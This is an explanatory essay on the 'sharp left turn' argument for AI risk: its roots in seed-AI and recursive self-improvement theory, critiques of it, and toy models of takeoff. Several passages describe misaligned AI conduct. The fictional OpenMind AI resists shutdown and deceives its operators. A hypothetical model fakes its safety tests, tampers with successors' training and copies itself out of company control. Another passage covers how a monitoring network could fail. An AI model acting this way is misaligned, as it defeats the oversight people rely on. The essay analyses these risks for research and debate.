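# The sharp left turn: a threshold of generality in place of recursive self-improvement

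## Background: seed AI, self-improvement and the rise of deep learning

The sharp left turn is a predicted point in the development of artificial intelligence when a system starts to work well far outside anything its developers trained it on, but its good behaviour does not carry over. Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit, made the argument in 2022. It is partly a claim about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Yudkowsky had for years defended an older theory, in which a fast takeoff comes from a machine repeatedly rewriting itself, with each improvement helping it make the next. The 2022 argument attributes a fast takeoff to a threshold of generality, which a system could cross without rewriting itself.

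### Training, generalization and alignment

Nearly all leading AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is in effect a very long formula with adjustable numbers called weights, and large networks have many billions of them. A language model is a network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or a piece of one. During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software scores the prediction with a loss, a number that is lower for better predictions. The loss is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. It is about 2.3 for a probability of one in ten and about 0.1 for nine in ten.

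Gradient descent is the procedure that brings the loss down. For each weight, the software works out how much the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly, and then moves the weight a small step in the opposite direction:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. After enough of these steps, over trillions of words, the model can write fluent prose and working code. Developers usually then train it on conversations and tasks, replacing the next-word loss with a score for good answers, but gradient descent still updates the weights in the same way. Nobody specifies how the network should do any of this. Gradient descent is an outer optimizer, a process that shapes a learner from outside, as natural selection shaped brains. It produces weights that work, but the developers only partly understand why.

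Generalization means performing well, or behaving as intended, on cases unlike those in training. Distribution shift is the difference between the situations a system was trained on and those in which it is later used. In an old and possibly apocryphal story, researchers trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs for the US Army. The network did very well on photographs the researchers had set aside for testing, but no better than chance when the Pentagon tried it. All the tank photographs had been taken on cloudy days and all the photographs of empty forest on sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. The test photographs had the same flaw, so testing on them did not reveal the problem.

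Alignment, the degree to which an AI pursues what its developers intend, is separate from ability. The tank network failed by being useless, which users notice quickly. A system might instead remain fully competent in a new situation but pursue something its developers never wanted. Training does not rule this out, because the loss depends only on outputs, so any aim that produces the right outputs in training gets the same score.

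### From Good's machine to the seed AI

The older theory of takeoff begins with *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

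Good's argument requires the machine to be a very capable engineer, but not to look inside itself. He discussed a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design its successor because it does not want to lose its job. He answered that the machine could still improve itself beyond recognition by acquiring new equipment. He also expected the first ultraintelligent machine to run on very large artificial neural circuitry and to learn from positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. His argument is weakest on the step from human level to far beyond it. He thought that if a machine of ordinary human ability were feasible, one at double the cost could probably be ultraintelligent, but he gave no real argument for that figure.

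Yudkowsky turned Good's observation into a plan for building AI. In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, he defined a seed AI as an AI designed to understand and modify itself, and so to improve itself recursively. Yudkowsky (2006), in the mailing-list post *Re: strong and weakly self improving processes*, dated the paper to 2002 and warned that many of his opinions had changed since. The paper contrasts weak with strong self-improvement. Human culture's self-improvement is weak because knowledge makes further knowledge easier to get, but the brains doing the work stay the same. A seed AI's would be strong because the gains would go into the system that makes the improvements.

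He expected the young AI to start with small parts of itself whose performance the programmers could measure, and the programmers to do most of the work for a long time. He also insisted that self-improvement was not an easy route to general intelligence, because the AI would already need a good deal of general intelligence before self-improvement could be effective, and somebody would have to build that part by other means.

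### The loop argument of 2008

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson debated, in a long series of blog posts, how fast takeoff would be and whether one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*). Yudkowsky expected a single AI to overtake everything else within weeks or hours, an event he called "FOOM". According to the essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution, with many people improving many technologies and no single moment when takeoff happened.

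Yudkowsky's case rests on a picture of progress as a stack of levels. Natural selection designs brains, brains develop methods of discovery such as science, those methods produce knowledge, and people use the knowledge to build things like bridges. Natural selection exerted roughly constant pressure, and brains improved at a steady or mildly accelerating rate. Over the last ten thousand years, brains stayed about the same while technology grew exponentially or a little faster. But building a better bridge does not improve the engineer's brain. If an AI is asked to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories, the task is ordinary programming, except that the AI uses such an algorithm itself. It can install the new one and use its improved memory on the next task, so its work improves the intelligence that does the work.

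He illustrated the effect with savings. If someone buys a bond and spends the interest, their accumulated income grows linearly, as y = m·t. If they reinvest the interest, dy/dt = m·y, and the total grows exponentially, as e^(m·t). In his stronger example, chip designers are themselves software running on the chips they design. If y is the time they have experienced and chip speed grows as e^y, then dy/dt = e^y, because faster chips also make the designers think faster. The solution, y = −ln(C − t), goes to infinity at the finite date C. The first doubling of speed takes about eighteen months, the second nine, the third four and a half, and the infinite series of doublings takes three years in total. Yudkowsky did not offer this as a forecast. Physical limits would stop the growth, and he doubted that anyone could describe a real self-improving AI by solving such equations.

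Yudkowsky claimed that a self-improvement loop should either level off or accelerate explosively. A moderate pace would require returns to diminish at exactly the right rate, which he thought very unlikely. Some loops level off. An optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, can process its own code once and become perhaps 50 percent faster, but further passes bring no improvement. EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that revised its own rules of thumb, improved for a few rounds and then stalled.

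Hanson found the growth mathematics unpersuasive. He pointed out that in a real economy dozens of things speed each other up, yet the economy still grows exponentially, with rare jumps to a faster rate. Anyone who models only two of them and leaves out diminishing returns can get a curve that goes to infinity. His test case was Douglas Engelbart, the computing pioneer whose team set out in the 1960s to build tools that would help them build better tools. They produced the mouse and a working hypertext system, but by the early 1970s Engelbart had lost most of his funding. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools need thousands of small insights, which mostly accumulate across a large community, while Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop had not been recursive enough.

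Hanson's main doubt was whether one project could pull far ahead of the rest. He distinguished a system's architecture, its few most important design choices, from its content, the many small pieces that developers can copy and trade. He thought humans had succeeded mainly through culture, and if AI likewise improves mainly by gathering content, the whole industry might grow very fast without any one project leaving the others behind. To win alone, a project would need many architectural insights in quick succession. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times more effective, and Hanson thought even that would be nowhere near enough.

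Yudkowsky later recast the dispute as a question about a single quantity. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, borrowed k from nuclear physics, where it stands for the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. For AI it would measure how much further improvement each improvement yields:

| Value of k | His name for it | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Fizzle | Extra thinking buys ever smaller gains, and self-improvement dies out |
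| Slightly above 1 | Combustion | AI gradually raises the growth rate of an economy that was growing anyway |
| Well above 1 | Explosion | One AI improves itself quickly, without waiting for new chip factories |

The 2008 argument left much unsettled. The equations show that closing a loop changes the shape of a growth curve, but they don't give a value for k, and Yudkowsky conceded that nobody understood the space of cognitive algorithms well enough to calculate it. The middle row is also a problem for the claim that loops flatline or blow up, since on his own account the world economy has stayed in roughly that state for many decades. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports a further objection from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who took over the gradualist side of the debate. He argued that AI that is mediocre at improving itself should exist before AI that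 is great at it, so the acceleration should start early and be visible.

The nuclear comparison also shows that the speed of a feedback loop depends on how long each cycle takes as well as how much each cycle gains. In the first reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow because a small share of the neutrons were released late. Yudkowsky noted that the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second if immediate neutrons alone had produced the same k.

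### The machine Yudkowsky expected and the networks that came

The loop argument is most natural for a small, clean program written by someone who understands intelligence. In the early 2000s deep learning, the training of networks with many layers, did not work, and according to Soares and Bensinger, in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?*, nothing else worked all that well either. It was reasonable to guess that progress would have to wait until people understood intelligence. Someone who did could then write such a program and let it do the rest of the work. Yudkowsky's best guess was a system of this sort, though he did not imagine programmers coding every piece of knowledge by hand.

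He was openly hostile to the alternative. In the 2008 debate he recalled being asked whether he used neural networks and answering "emphatically not". He argued that not knowing how a system works is no reason for it to work, and that even if it did, its builders would have no reason to expect a good outcome. He listed five ways people hoped to build AI without understanding intelligence, and granted that two of them, copying a human brain neuron by neuron and rerunning evolution on an enormous computer, would eventually succeed. He made no such concession about the first on his list, which was to buy a computer as powerful as a brain and run the best available neural network algorithms on it. Of the five, that is the closest to what developers went on to do. Good's 1965 guess has held up better on this point.

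Soares and Bensinger concede that MIRI was slow to see how far deep learning might go. In January 2015 Soares put the chance that it would lead all the way to general AI at between 10 and 40 percent. Both also say that MIRI talked about self-improvement mainly to answer people who doubted that machines could far exceed humans, and less because it expected a seed AI. A commenter on their post objected that MIRI had intended to build one, citing its website from around 2006, when it was called the Singularity Institute. The commenter seems right about the institute's plans, but MIRI could have planned to build a seed AI and also used the idea to answer doubters.

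A trained network makes a poor seed AI. To improve itself part by part, a system has to know what its parts do, and gradient descent doesn't reveal what each weight does. Even a network with full access to its own weights would have only billions of numbers that its developers can't interpret either. The usual way to get a better network is to train a new one with more data, more computing power or a better method, which can take months. A network skilled at programming could help with this work, much like Good's machine that designs machines. But each round of improvement would still require a training run, so the process is slow for much the same reason that Fermi's reactor was.

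Yudkowsky's case for a sudden jump in AI capability had never depended only on recursive self-improvement. During the debate he called self-improvement the biggest break with the past, but far from the only one. An AI might suddenly gain much more computing power by renting it or by taking over badly defended machines. Or general intelligence might have a threshold, so that a mind becomes far more powerful once its last necessary part is in place. He thought the gap between chimpanzees and humans "lightly suggests" such a threshold, but he gave the idea only a few paragraphs. Once the leading systems were trained networks, the seed AI idea could no longer explain where a sudden jump would come from, but a threshold might, because it does not require an AI to rewrite its own code.

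## What the 2022 argument says, premise by premise

In June 2022 the idea of a threshold became the main point of a post by Soares, *A central AI alignment problem*, which introduced the phrase "sharp left turn". Soares wrote the post with help from Rob Bensinger and admitted that he was not very happy with it. At the central point he said he was summarizing his view instead of arguing for it, so a reader has to put the premises in order. There are three:

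1. At some point an AI system will work well far outside its training, well enough to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology and to threaten the whole world more or less alone.
2. The system will probably not need explicit training in its most dangerous feats.
3. Its alignment will not generalize along with its capabilities.

Soares concluded that the safeguards developers had trained into the system beforehand would fail when they mattered, unless someone found a way to keep the system aligned through the turn or to align it afterwards. He did not think this was impossibly hard, and compared it to other sciences that people have mastered. He said he was pessimistic because almost nobody seemed to be working on it.

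### What each premise claims

The first premise is only about ability. Soares uses "far outside its training" to mean domains that let a system reshape the world, as humans do and chimpanzees do not. He gives no timescale, and he says in a footnote that recursive self-improvement is just one way to reach that ability.

His example for the second premise is the Moon landing, which humans achieved without natural selection first weeding out bad rocket engineers over many generations. Yudkowsky gave a more practical reason in *AGI Ruin*, his list, published the same month, of 43 reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. Training by trial and error takes a huge number of attempts, and it isn't practical to fail a million times at building nanotechnology. So an AI that succeeds at something that large must have carried its abilities over from easier tasks. Safety training has a similar problem,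 because developers can't let a dangerous system try to kill them and then lower its score. They have to train good behaviour in safe conditions and rely on it to hold in dangerous ones.

Yudkowsky also argued that developers can't confine an AI's abilities to the tasks they choose, since any method for driving red cars also works for blue ones. The blogger lc disputes this in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (April 2026). lc points out that AI companies spend billions of dollars on training tasks for particular skills, and that the skills they pay for improve much faster than the rest. A commenter replied that models trained as software engineers have also become good lawyers. They could both be right about current models, because the premise requires only that skills transfer enough to make the dangerous feats possible. But if companies must train most skills one by one, they have more warning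 of dangerous abilities and more control over which ones appear.

In the third premise, Soares claims that the AI's good behaviour was shallow all along. Training gave it habits that matched the developers' intentions in familiar situations, but not the goals they intended, and this becomes clear in unfamiliar situations. He is not claiming that the AI turns against its developers at the moment of the sharp left turn, or even that its goals change. His main evidence is that humans invented contraception although natural selection had shaped them to reproduce. His theoretical reason is that many kinds of training push a system towards accurate and useful thinking, while nothing pushes as strongly towards the goals its developers want.

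Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, traces Soares's post to *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky stated its core claim: "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far." *AGI Ruin* also includes a step that Soares mostly leaves implicit. Engineers normally learn from failures, but above some level of AI capability a failure kills everyone, so developers must succeed on what Yudkowsky calls the "first critical try". Without this step, developers could learn from an alignment failure at the turn and fix it.

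Yudkowsky also doubts that developers will have seen all the important problems by then. One such problem is an AI that behaves well to deceive its programmers. If that problem is typical in how early it appears, about half of the problems of superintelligence will appear later. This is a guess about ordering, but it shows why he thinks a clean record in weaker systems is little evidence that stronger ones will be safe.

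### OpenMind

Soares illustrates the argument with a fictional developer called OpenMind. The company trains an AI in video games and simulated worlds, where it learns to pursue an objective that operators describe in English. To make the AI easy to shut down, OpenMind trains it to let characters marked as operators remove it from a game. To limit its side effects, OpenMind trains it not to strip-mine the landscape in Minecraft, a building game. The AI also learns to answer moral questions, such as whether to poison an operator's opponent, as easily as any other kind. The staff conclude that alignment was easy and they were lucky.

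Then the AI starts to generalize far beyond the games. It still avoids convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely, as OpenMind trained it to, because an accurate view of the world helps with almost any aim. But its shutdown training stops working, because an AI that is switched off can't achieve its aims. Once it can reason about this, it has a motive to avoid shutdown, and to deceive the operators if deception helps.

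Soares wrote the ending himself, so the story is no evidence that real training would fail this way. It does show why he discounts OpenMind's tests, which all took place in settings where the AI had no real chance to resist. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that an AI first considers actually overpowering its creators at a point when it expects to succeed. Developers can imitate that choice in a toy world and train against the bad option, but he expects the result to be a patchwork that a much smarter system would break. Much depends on whether the AI learned a narrow rule about certain characters in certain games or learned to defer to the people in charge of it, and neither OpenMind's tests nor the story can show which.

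### Why Soares expects better tools to fail too

A natural response is that a careful company would do more than OpenMind did. In a follow-up post, Soares reviewed a series of research proposals and argued that most fail to address the problem. He stressed that he might be describing other people's plans unfairly.

One proposal was to train a second network alongside the AI to report what the AI knows. If the AI began to consider deception, the second network would reveal this and the developers could train that away. Soares argued that this could fail at the turn because the AI's new abilities might not have come from gradient descent, in which case further gradient descent might not correct them easily or quickly. The AI might also start thinking in concepts that the second network couldn't read. He imagined researchers scanning mammal brains throughout their evolution. The researchers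 would get good at decoding vision, but their tools would be of little use when a species appeared that did abstract mathematics. If the second network did keep up, it would have gone through a sharp left turn of its own, and the developers would need some reason to trust its reports.

The researcher Vivek Hebbar objected that each training step changes an AI's aims as well as its capabilities, so with a good enough measure of success, developers could keep training until the AI was both capable and aligned. Soares answered that this assumes all of the AI's capability gains come from training. He expected many to come from elsewhere, much as modern humans owe a large part of their abilities to culture and textbooks.

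This looks like the most important disagreement about existing safeguards. If an AI becomes more capable mainly through training, its developers get a chance to correct its behaviour at every step, at least in the situations they can test. But its abilities can grow a long way between corrections if it improves mainly while in use, by keeping notes or working out better methods, and Soares's argument is much stronger in that case. He claimed that no plan could succeed without solving this problem, not that solving it would be enough for safety.

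### What "sharp" has to mean

In August 2022, Victoria Krakovna, Vikrant Varma, Ramana Kumar and Mary Phuong of the AI laboratory DeepMind broke the argument into separate claims in a post titled *Refining the Sharp Left Turn threat model*.

| Claim | Content | Needed? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capabilities generalize to many domains without training specific to them | Yes |
| 1a | Capabilities in all these domains generalize at the same time | Optional |
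| 1b | The change is a discrete transition and not a continuous one | Optional |
| 2 | Alignment techniques that worked before fail during the transition | Yes |
| 3 | Humans can't intervene to prevent the transition or to align the system | Yes |

Claim 1 covers Soares's first two premises and claim 2 his third. Claim 3 makes explicit his unstated premise that people will not repair the damage in time. Krakovna and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. People might not notice the transition, because it is too fast or they aren't paying attention. Or they might notice it but not make enough progress on alignment before it is too late.

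"Sharp" can mean at least three things. A change can be fast, taking weeks instead of years; simultaneous, with many abilities arriving together; or discontinuous, with a gap between one level of ability and the next. A change can have one of these properties without the others. An ability that doubles every week grows fast without a gap, and a dozen abilities could rise together over twenty years.

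The conclusion does not strictly need any of the three, though each makes it more likely. An AI that became good at deception long before it became good at engineering might get caught while it was still fairly harmless, and simultaneous gains would remove that warning. A discontinuity would leave researchers no intermediate system to study. Speed matters only relative to how quickly people respond. Byrnes expects the turn to take perhaps a couple of years rather than a single training run, but he is still pessimistic because he thinks people will waste the time.

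Danger can also rise sharply while ability does not. lc observed in April 2026 that the fast capability gains Yudkowsky expected had not arrived and that AI systems were getting more powerful gradually. A commenter replied by imagining a series of releases, each a normal improvement on the one before. Several pass their safety tests and really are harmless. The next is just capable enough to fake the tests, tamper with the training of its successors and copy itself out of the company's control, so the risk goes from almost none to very high in one release. If this is right, smooth progress is weaker evidence against the turn than it first appears. But it also weakens the case for calling the turn a jump in general ability, since the jump is only in what the AI can do without being stopped.

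### How much DeepMind's researchers accepted

Krakovna later compared the sharp left turn with the threat model in *Clarifying AI X-risk* (Kenton, Shah, Lindner and colleagues, 2022), which was the consensus of part of DeepMind's safety team. The threat model describes the route they thought most likely if misaligned AI did cause an existential catastrophe. In this scenario, developers scale up deep learning models and fine-tune them with human feedback. Some of that feedback rewards the wrong behaviour, and some of what the AI learns generalizes into a goal nobody intended. The AI then seeks power and hides that it is doing so, and society responds inadequately to the warning signs.

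Krakovna considered the sharp left turn a special case of this wider consensus model. In both, capabilities generalize far and humans fail to intervene. The consensus model does not require capability gains to be simultaneous or discontinuous. It requires alignment techniques to fall short somewhere, for example by missing an AI's deceptive reasoning, but not to be fundamentally unsuited to more capable systems. So a researcher can reject every claim specific to the sharp left turn and still think AI could cause a catastrophe.

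*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (Krakovna, August 2022) is a survey in which eight team members rated each argument on Yudkowsky's list. They broadly agreed that an AI's abilities will spread to problems its developers would rather it didn't solve, that training on a precise loss does not produce a system that pursues that loss, that some problems first appear in dangerous conditions, and that accepting correction conflicts with goal-directed reasoning.

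The points closest to Soares's third premise were among the most controversial. The team was divided on whether capabilities generalize further than alignment, and on whether general intelligence has a simple core that alignment lacks. One respondent suggested that "help this agent" might be a fairly simple core for alignment. The team was also divided on whether fast gains would break many safeguards at once, and one person who mostly agreed added that fast gains need not be discontinuous. Another respondent didn't think the sharp left turn was that likely. Someone else asked why developers should rely on alignment generalizing when they could train directly for what they want in the dangerous situations. Yudkowsky would reply that the first serious mistake in those situations would leave no chance to try again.

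The survey covered only eight people on one team, and some of them rated one-line summaries instead of the original arguments. Respondents often agreed with a statement but not with how much it mattered, and a single rating could not express both. Krakovna later guessed that the overall pattern still held or had moved somewhat towards disagreement, but she had not repeated the survey. Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that he knew of no "particularly compelling argument" that AI systems end up with catastrophically wrong goals by default, but he found the possibility plausible enough to justify a lot of work on preventing it.

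### What would count against it

The argument may seem unfalsifiable, since well-behaved AI systems don't count against it. Soares raised this objection himself and said in advance that he would not be moved much if language models learned to answer moral questions as well as other questions, or if systems scored better and better on measures of alignment. He expected both to happen before the turn and to create a false sense of security. He also conceded that, as a result, people who were sceptical in 2022 would probably stay sceptical until it was too late.

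There is nothing wrong with this in principle. An observation favours one theory over another only to the extent that the theories give it different probabilities:

odds after = odds before × P(observation | turn) / P(observation | no turn)

Suppose, for illustration, that a believer in the turn gives good behaviour in today's models a 90 percent chance and a sceptic gives it 95 percent. Seeing good behaviour then multiplies the odds of a turn by about 0.95, which barely lowers them. Since it doesn't raise the odds, support for the theory has to come from other evidence. Soares says that most of the advance evidence he expects is evidence people already have.

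Soares's list of what could change his mind is thinner. A technical understanding of intelligence might do it. So might AI systems passing certain capability thresholds without a sharp left turn, though he did not say which thresholds and only hoped to recognise them when he saw them. A full superintelligence that had never gone through a turn would certainly convince him, but too late to be useful. Ordinary AI progress could be expected to supply only the second kind of evidence, and nobody else can check for it because Soares has not named the thresholds.

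lc makes a similar complaint about *AGI Ruin*. Phrases such as "sufficiently powerful" and "far out-of-distribution" do most of the work in it, lc argues, and Yudkowsky does not say how powerful or how far. Paul Christiano made more specific predictions in his 2022 reply to the list, and in lc's judgement they have held up better. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, took on the wider case for AI catastrophe and complained that it has no standard argument or single text to answer. One reader objected that Yudkowsky had long ago dealt with the demand that only empirical evidence should count.

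The sharp left turn was set out in writing, so the complaint about a missing text does not apply to it. Parts of the argument are also testable, since researchers can measure how far abilities spread beyond training and whether good behaviour survives as models become more capable. The complaint about vagueness is mostly fair. Yudkowsky gave examples of a dangerous level, such as an AI able to build nanotechnology and to pay someone over the internet to mix the ingredients. But he says an unaligned AI at that level kills everyone, so those examples can't serve as a test. He and Soares would have needed to name a lower level of ability and say how they expected a system to behave at that level.

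## How the claim differs from recursive self-improvement

Soares expected readers to mistake the sharp left turn for recursive self-improvement, which he considered only one way the turn could happen. He meant something more like "intelligence that is general enough to be dangerous". Humans don't understand or control their own minds well enough to redesign them, yet they are more capable than any other animal.

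Recursive self-improvement is a theory about how fast ability grows when AI does some of the work of improving AI, while the generality threshold is a theory about how much a system can do at a given level of ability, however it reached that level. Either could be true without the other, or both could be true.

| | Recursive self-improvement | Generality threshold |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The speed at which ability grows | The number of domains that a little more ability opens up |
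| What drives it | AI's own work on AI | Ordinary training, or learning while in use |
| What people would see beforehand | Progress in AI speeding up, with ever shorter doublings | Steady progress, and little competence outside the trained domains |
| What would stop it | Diminishing returns, slow experiments, scarce chips, or keeping AI out of AI research | Ending training, and limiting learning in use, below the threshold |

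### A toy model of each

For self-improvement, let I be a system's ability, and suppose that the rate of growth depends on how much ability there already is:

dI/dt = I^1.5

Because the exponent is above 1, doubling the ability makes it grow about 2.8 times as fast. Starting from I = 1, the solution is I = 4/(2 − t)². Ability reaches 4 at t = 1, 16 at t = 1.5, 100 at t = 1.8 and 10,000 at t = 1.98, and goes to infinity at t = 2. Each doubling takes about 71 percent as long as the one before.

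The shape of the growth curve depends mostly on the exponent p. If p is above 1, the curve goes to infinity at t = 1/(p − 1), so lowering p from 1.5 to 1.1 delays this from t = 2 to t = 10. If p is 1, growth is exponential and never reaches infinity. If p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, even though the AI is still improving itself.

For the threshold, let ability A rise by one point a year and never speed up. What changes suddenly is s, the share of domains in which the system is competent:

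s = 1 / (1 + e^(−4(A − 10)))

| Ability | 8 | 9 | 9.5 | 10 | 10.5 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of domains | 0.03% | 1.8% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% | 99.97% |

In the two years when its ability A rises from 9 to 11, the system goes from being competent in fewer than 2% of domains to being competent in nearly all of them. It does not work on improving itself during that time, and its ability rises at the same rate as in any other two years.

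Someone watching the self-improving system would see each doubling take less time than the last from the start, and could fit a curve to estimate the date. A threshold gives much less warning. Measurements of A show a straight line, and measurements of s show almost nothing until about a year before the midpoint. To forecast the jump, an observer would have to know that the threshold is at 10. In the real case, nobody knows where the threshold is or whether there is one.

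The models also differ afterwards. The self-improvement curve keeps getting steeper until something outside the equation stops it. The threshold curve levels off as the system nears competence in every domain, even though A keeps rising by one point a year. So a threshold alone produces a sudden gain in breadth but no runaway growth. It is as dangerous as Soares expects only if broad competence just past the threshold is already enough to threaten the world, or if something else then makes the system more capable.

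Neither model is evidence that real AI systems behave this way. The threshold model also depends on how ability is scaled. Ability has no natural unit, and stretching the scale between 9 and 11 turns the same S-curve into a gentle slope. The claim is empirical only if researchers measure ability independently of the domains it opens up, for example by the computing power used in training or by how well a model predicts text.

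### How the proponents changed their account

Yudkowsky did not make this separation so sharply in 2008, when his case rested mainly on self-improvement. He began to link the two less closely in 2017, after the AI company DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without any human games. It ran on four of Google's AI chips and was superhuman within three days. Hanson had expected AI to depend on accumulated knowledge, but AlphaGo Zero played better than the earlier versions without using centuries of human Go knowledge.

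In about two years, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far beyond any human. Yudkowsky cited this speed in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* and concluded that "you don't even need self-improvement to get things that look like FOOM", his term for a very fast takeoff. He acknowledged that most of his argument for FOOM had been about self-improvement, but said he had also put a lot of weight on the jump in generality from other primates to humans.

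AlphaGo Zero is decent evidence that a program can quickly pass the range of human ability without redesigning itself, but poor evidence for a generality threshold, since it mastered only one game. Go also has fixed rules, a clear winner and as many practice games as the available computing power allows. Yudkowsky conceded that AlphaGo wasn't general and that Go was a closed system, though he thought its progress still counted against the expectation that AI would advance slowly and one domain at a time.

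The AI researcher Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed the older argument, recursive self-improvement, in a 2021 written exchange. Ngo complained that Yudkowsky's early work had relied too much on one powerful abstraction and too little on how messy such abstractions get in practice. Yudkowsky did not think messiness was the problem. He compared his mistake to what he called the Law of Earlier Failure, that people usually fail at some dull obstacle before they reach the interesting one. For example, a company might worry about scaling its app to a million users and then be unable to hire enough programmers to build it.

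Yudkowsky had looked for the strongest answer to Hanson and found it in self-improvement. He had overlooked a more boring way Hanson could be wrong, in which somebody uses 10,000 AI chips on a problem and it simply works. On this account, the argument about self-improvement was correct, but adding computing power produced results first.

Ngo replied that a forecast also assumes that nothing else will make it less relevant. If something does, an argument that is correct about its own subject can still be wrong as a forecast. Yudkowsky agreed, and added that people should learn to state such assumptions explicitly. Ngo seems right, and his point also applies to the newer theory. Anyone who expects the danger to arrive with a generality threshold is assuming that no more mundane danger arrives first, such as an AI that does serious damage with a few narrow skills.

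In the same exchange, Yudkowsky said he had always presented self-improvement as a way for already capable AI to go much further, not as the way it would reach human-level generality. The record mostly supports him, since his paper on seed AI required a good deal of general intelligence first. But the paper also described the young AI improving small parts of itself along the way, so self-improvement was meant to contribute below human level too. In 2021, he still expected FOOM from any sufficiently smart AI that escaped control.

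Soares and Bensinger gave the fullest version of the new account in 2022. They called recursive self-improvement a "super conservative" argument that AI can far surpass humans. They now thought people might fumble their way to an AI that "can do crazy stuff" before it did much self-improvement. The first general AI's mind might be so messy that it could work out nanotechnology before it understood its own workings. They still saw a decent chance that self-improvement would play an important early role.

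They also claimed that events had vindicated the argument, because programs like AlphaZero had far surpassed humans at board games. But AlphaZero's success doesn't show that self-improvement was the right reason to expect AI to outdo people. Many theories predict that it will, and Hanson also expected machines to transform the economy.

The commenter who quoted the plan to build a seed AI from the Singularity Institute's 2006 website also cited Yudkowsky's 2011 debate with Hanson. In that debate, Yudkowsky jokingly called the organisation the "Institute for Carefully Programmed Intelligence Explosions". He said he pictured a small team gaining some deep insights, working on them for a while and building an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. It is hard to read this as just an argument against people who thought machines would never surpass humans.

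This was a substantial revision, although Yudkowsky had already raised the idea of a threshold in 2008. By 2022 self-improvement had gone from the main expected route to one of several, and what had been a side argument had taken its place. Soares came close to admitting this when he guessed, in reply to Christiano, that he or Yudkowsky had previously confused the threshold for self-improvement with other critical thresholds. In his view, rapid capability gains begin at whichever threshold comes first, and self-improvement would come first only in an unusually clean mind, which neural networks are not.

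The recursive self-improvement argument at least described a mechanism, a feedback loop, though nobody could quantify it. The threshold argument requires a separate explanation of why competence would spread so suddenly, and in 2022 it relied heavily on the single example of human evolution.

### Notes and training data

The distinction is easy to draw for a seed AI and an early human, but harder for systems that improve by other means. A useful test is whether each gain improves whatever produces the next one.

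An AI that writes notes to itself can show either weak or recursive self-improvement, depending on what it writes. Its weights stay the same, but it can use its notes the next time it meets a similar problem. In Yudkowsky's old terms this is weak self-improvement, like human culture. It fits the threshold theory better than the loop theory, because notes help little until a system is general enough to write useful ones and apply them to new problems. But if the AI uses its notes to write a better program for searching them, it has improved part of its own memory, which is very close to the example Yudkowsky used in 2008 to explain recursion.

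Some evidence suggests that stronger models gain more from working on a problem for longer. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) had 20 AI models plan machine-learning experiments over up to 40 hours of chip time, with tools for keeping notes and reading reports on their earlier attempts. Only 21 percent of runs by OpenAI's GPT-5 still improved their solution after the thirtieth hour, compared with 43 percent of runs by Anthropic's newer Fable 5.1. Older models such as OpenAI's o1 often got stuck near their first solution. The experiment did not isolate the effect of the notes, but its results fit the idea that accumulated work helps more capable systems more.

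An AI that gathers its own training data is closer to a self-improvement loop. As AlphaGo Zero's network got stronger, it played better games against itself, and learning from those games made it stronger still. Yudkowsky counted this as progress without self-improvement. That is reasonable if self-improvement means redesigning one's own learning method, because DeepMind's engineers wrote that method and the program never changed it. But AlphaGo Zero, his best example of FOOM without self-improvement, did improve itself under a looser definition.

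Language models can now do some of the work of training language models. The Decoder, a news site, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had trained a smaller model called Luna, starting from an already trained version of Luna and a fairly vague prompt. This was not recursive self-improvement, because Luna was weaker than Sol and was not going to train Sol's successor. It would be recursive if Sol did the same work on its own successor and the successor then did that work better.

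### AI that does AI research

The automation of AI research is the hardest case, partly because people use "recursive self-improvement" to mean several different things. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published a note on this in July 2026. Two METR researchers had worked with seven other economists on models of how AI could speed up its own development. They found that some writers use the term whenever AI helps to improve AI at all. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, and still others for a process that runs without people. The METR researchers avoided using it as a technical term and asked how strong the feedback was.

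The toy equation shows why that is a sensible choice. Any exponent above zero gives some feedback, but faster-than-exponential growth needs an exponent above 1. Whether people take part is a separate matter, since a fully automated loop could have an exponent of 0.8 and gradually slow down, while a laboratory of human researchers and AI assistants could have one of 1.2. According to the METR note, the most uncertain quantity is how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. The loop could also stall for lack of data, chips or time for experiments. The METR researchers did not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

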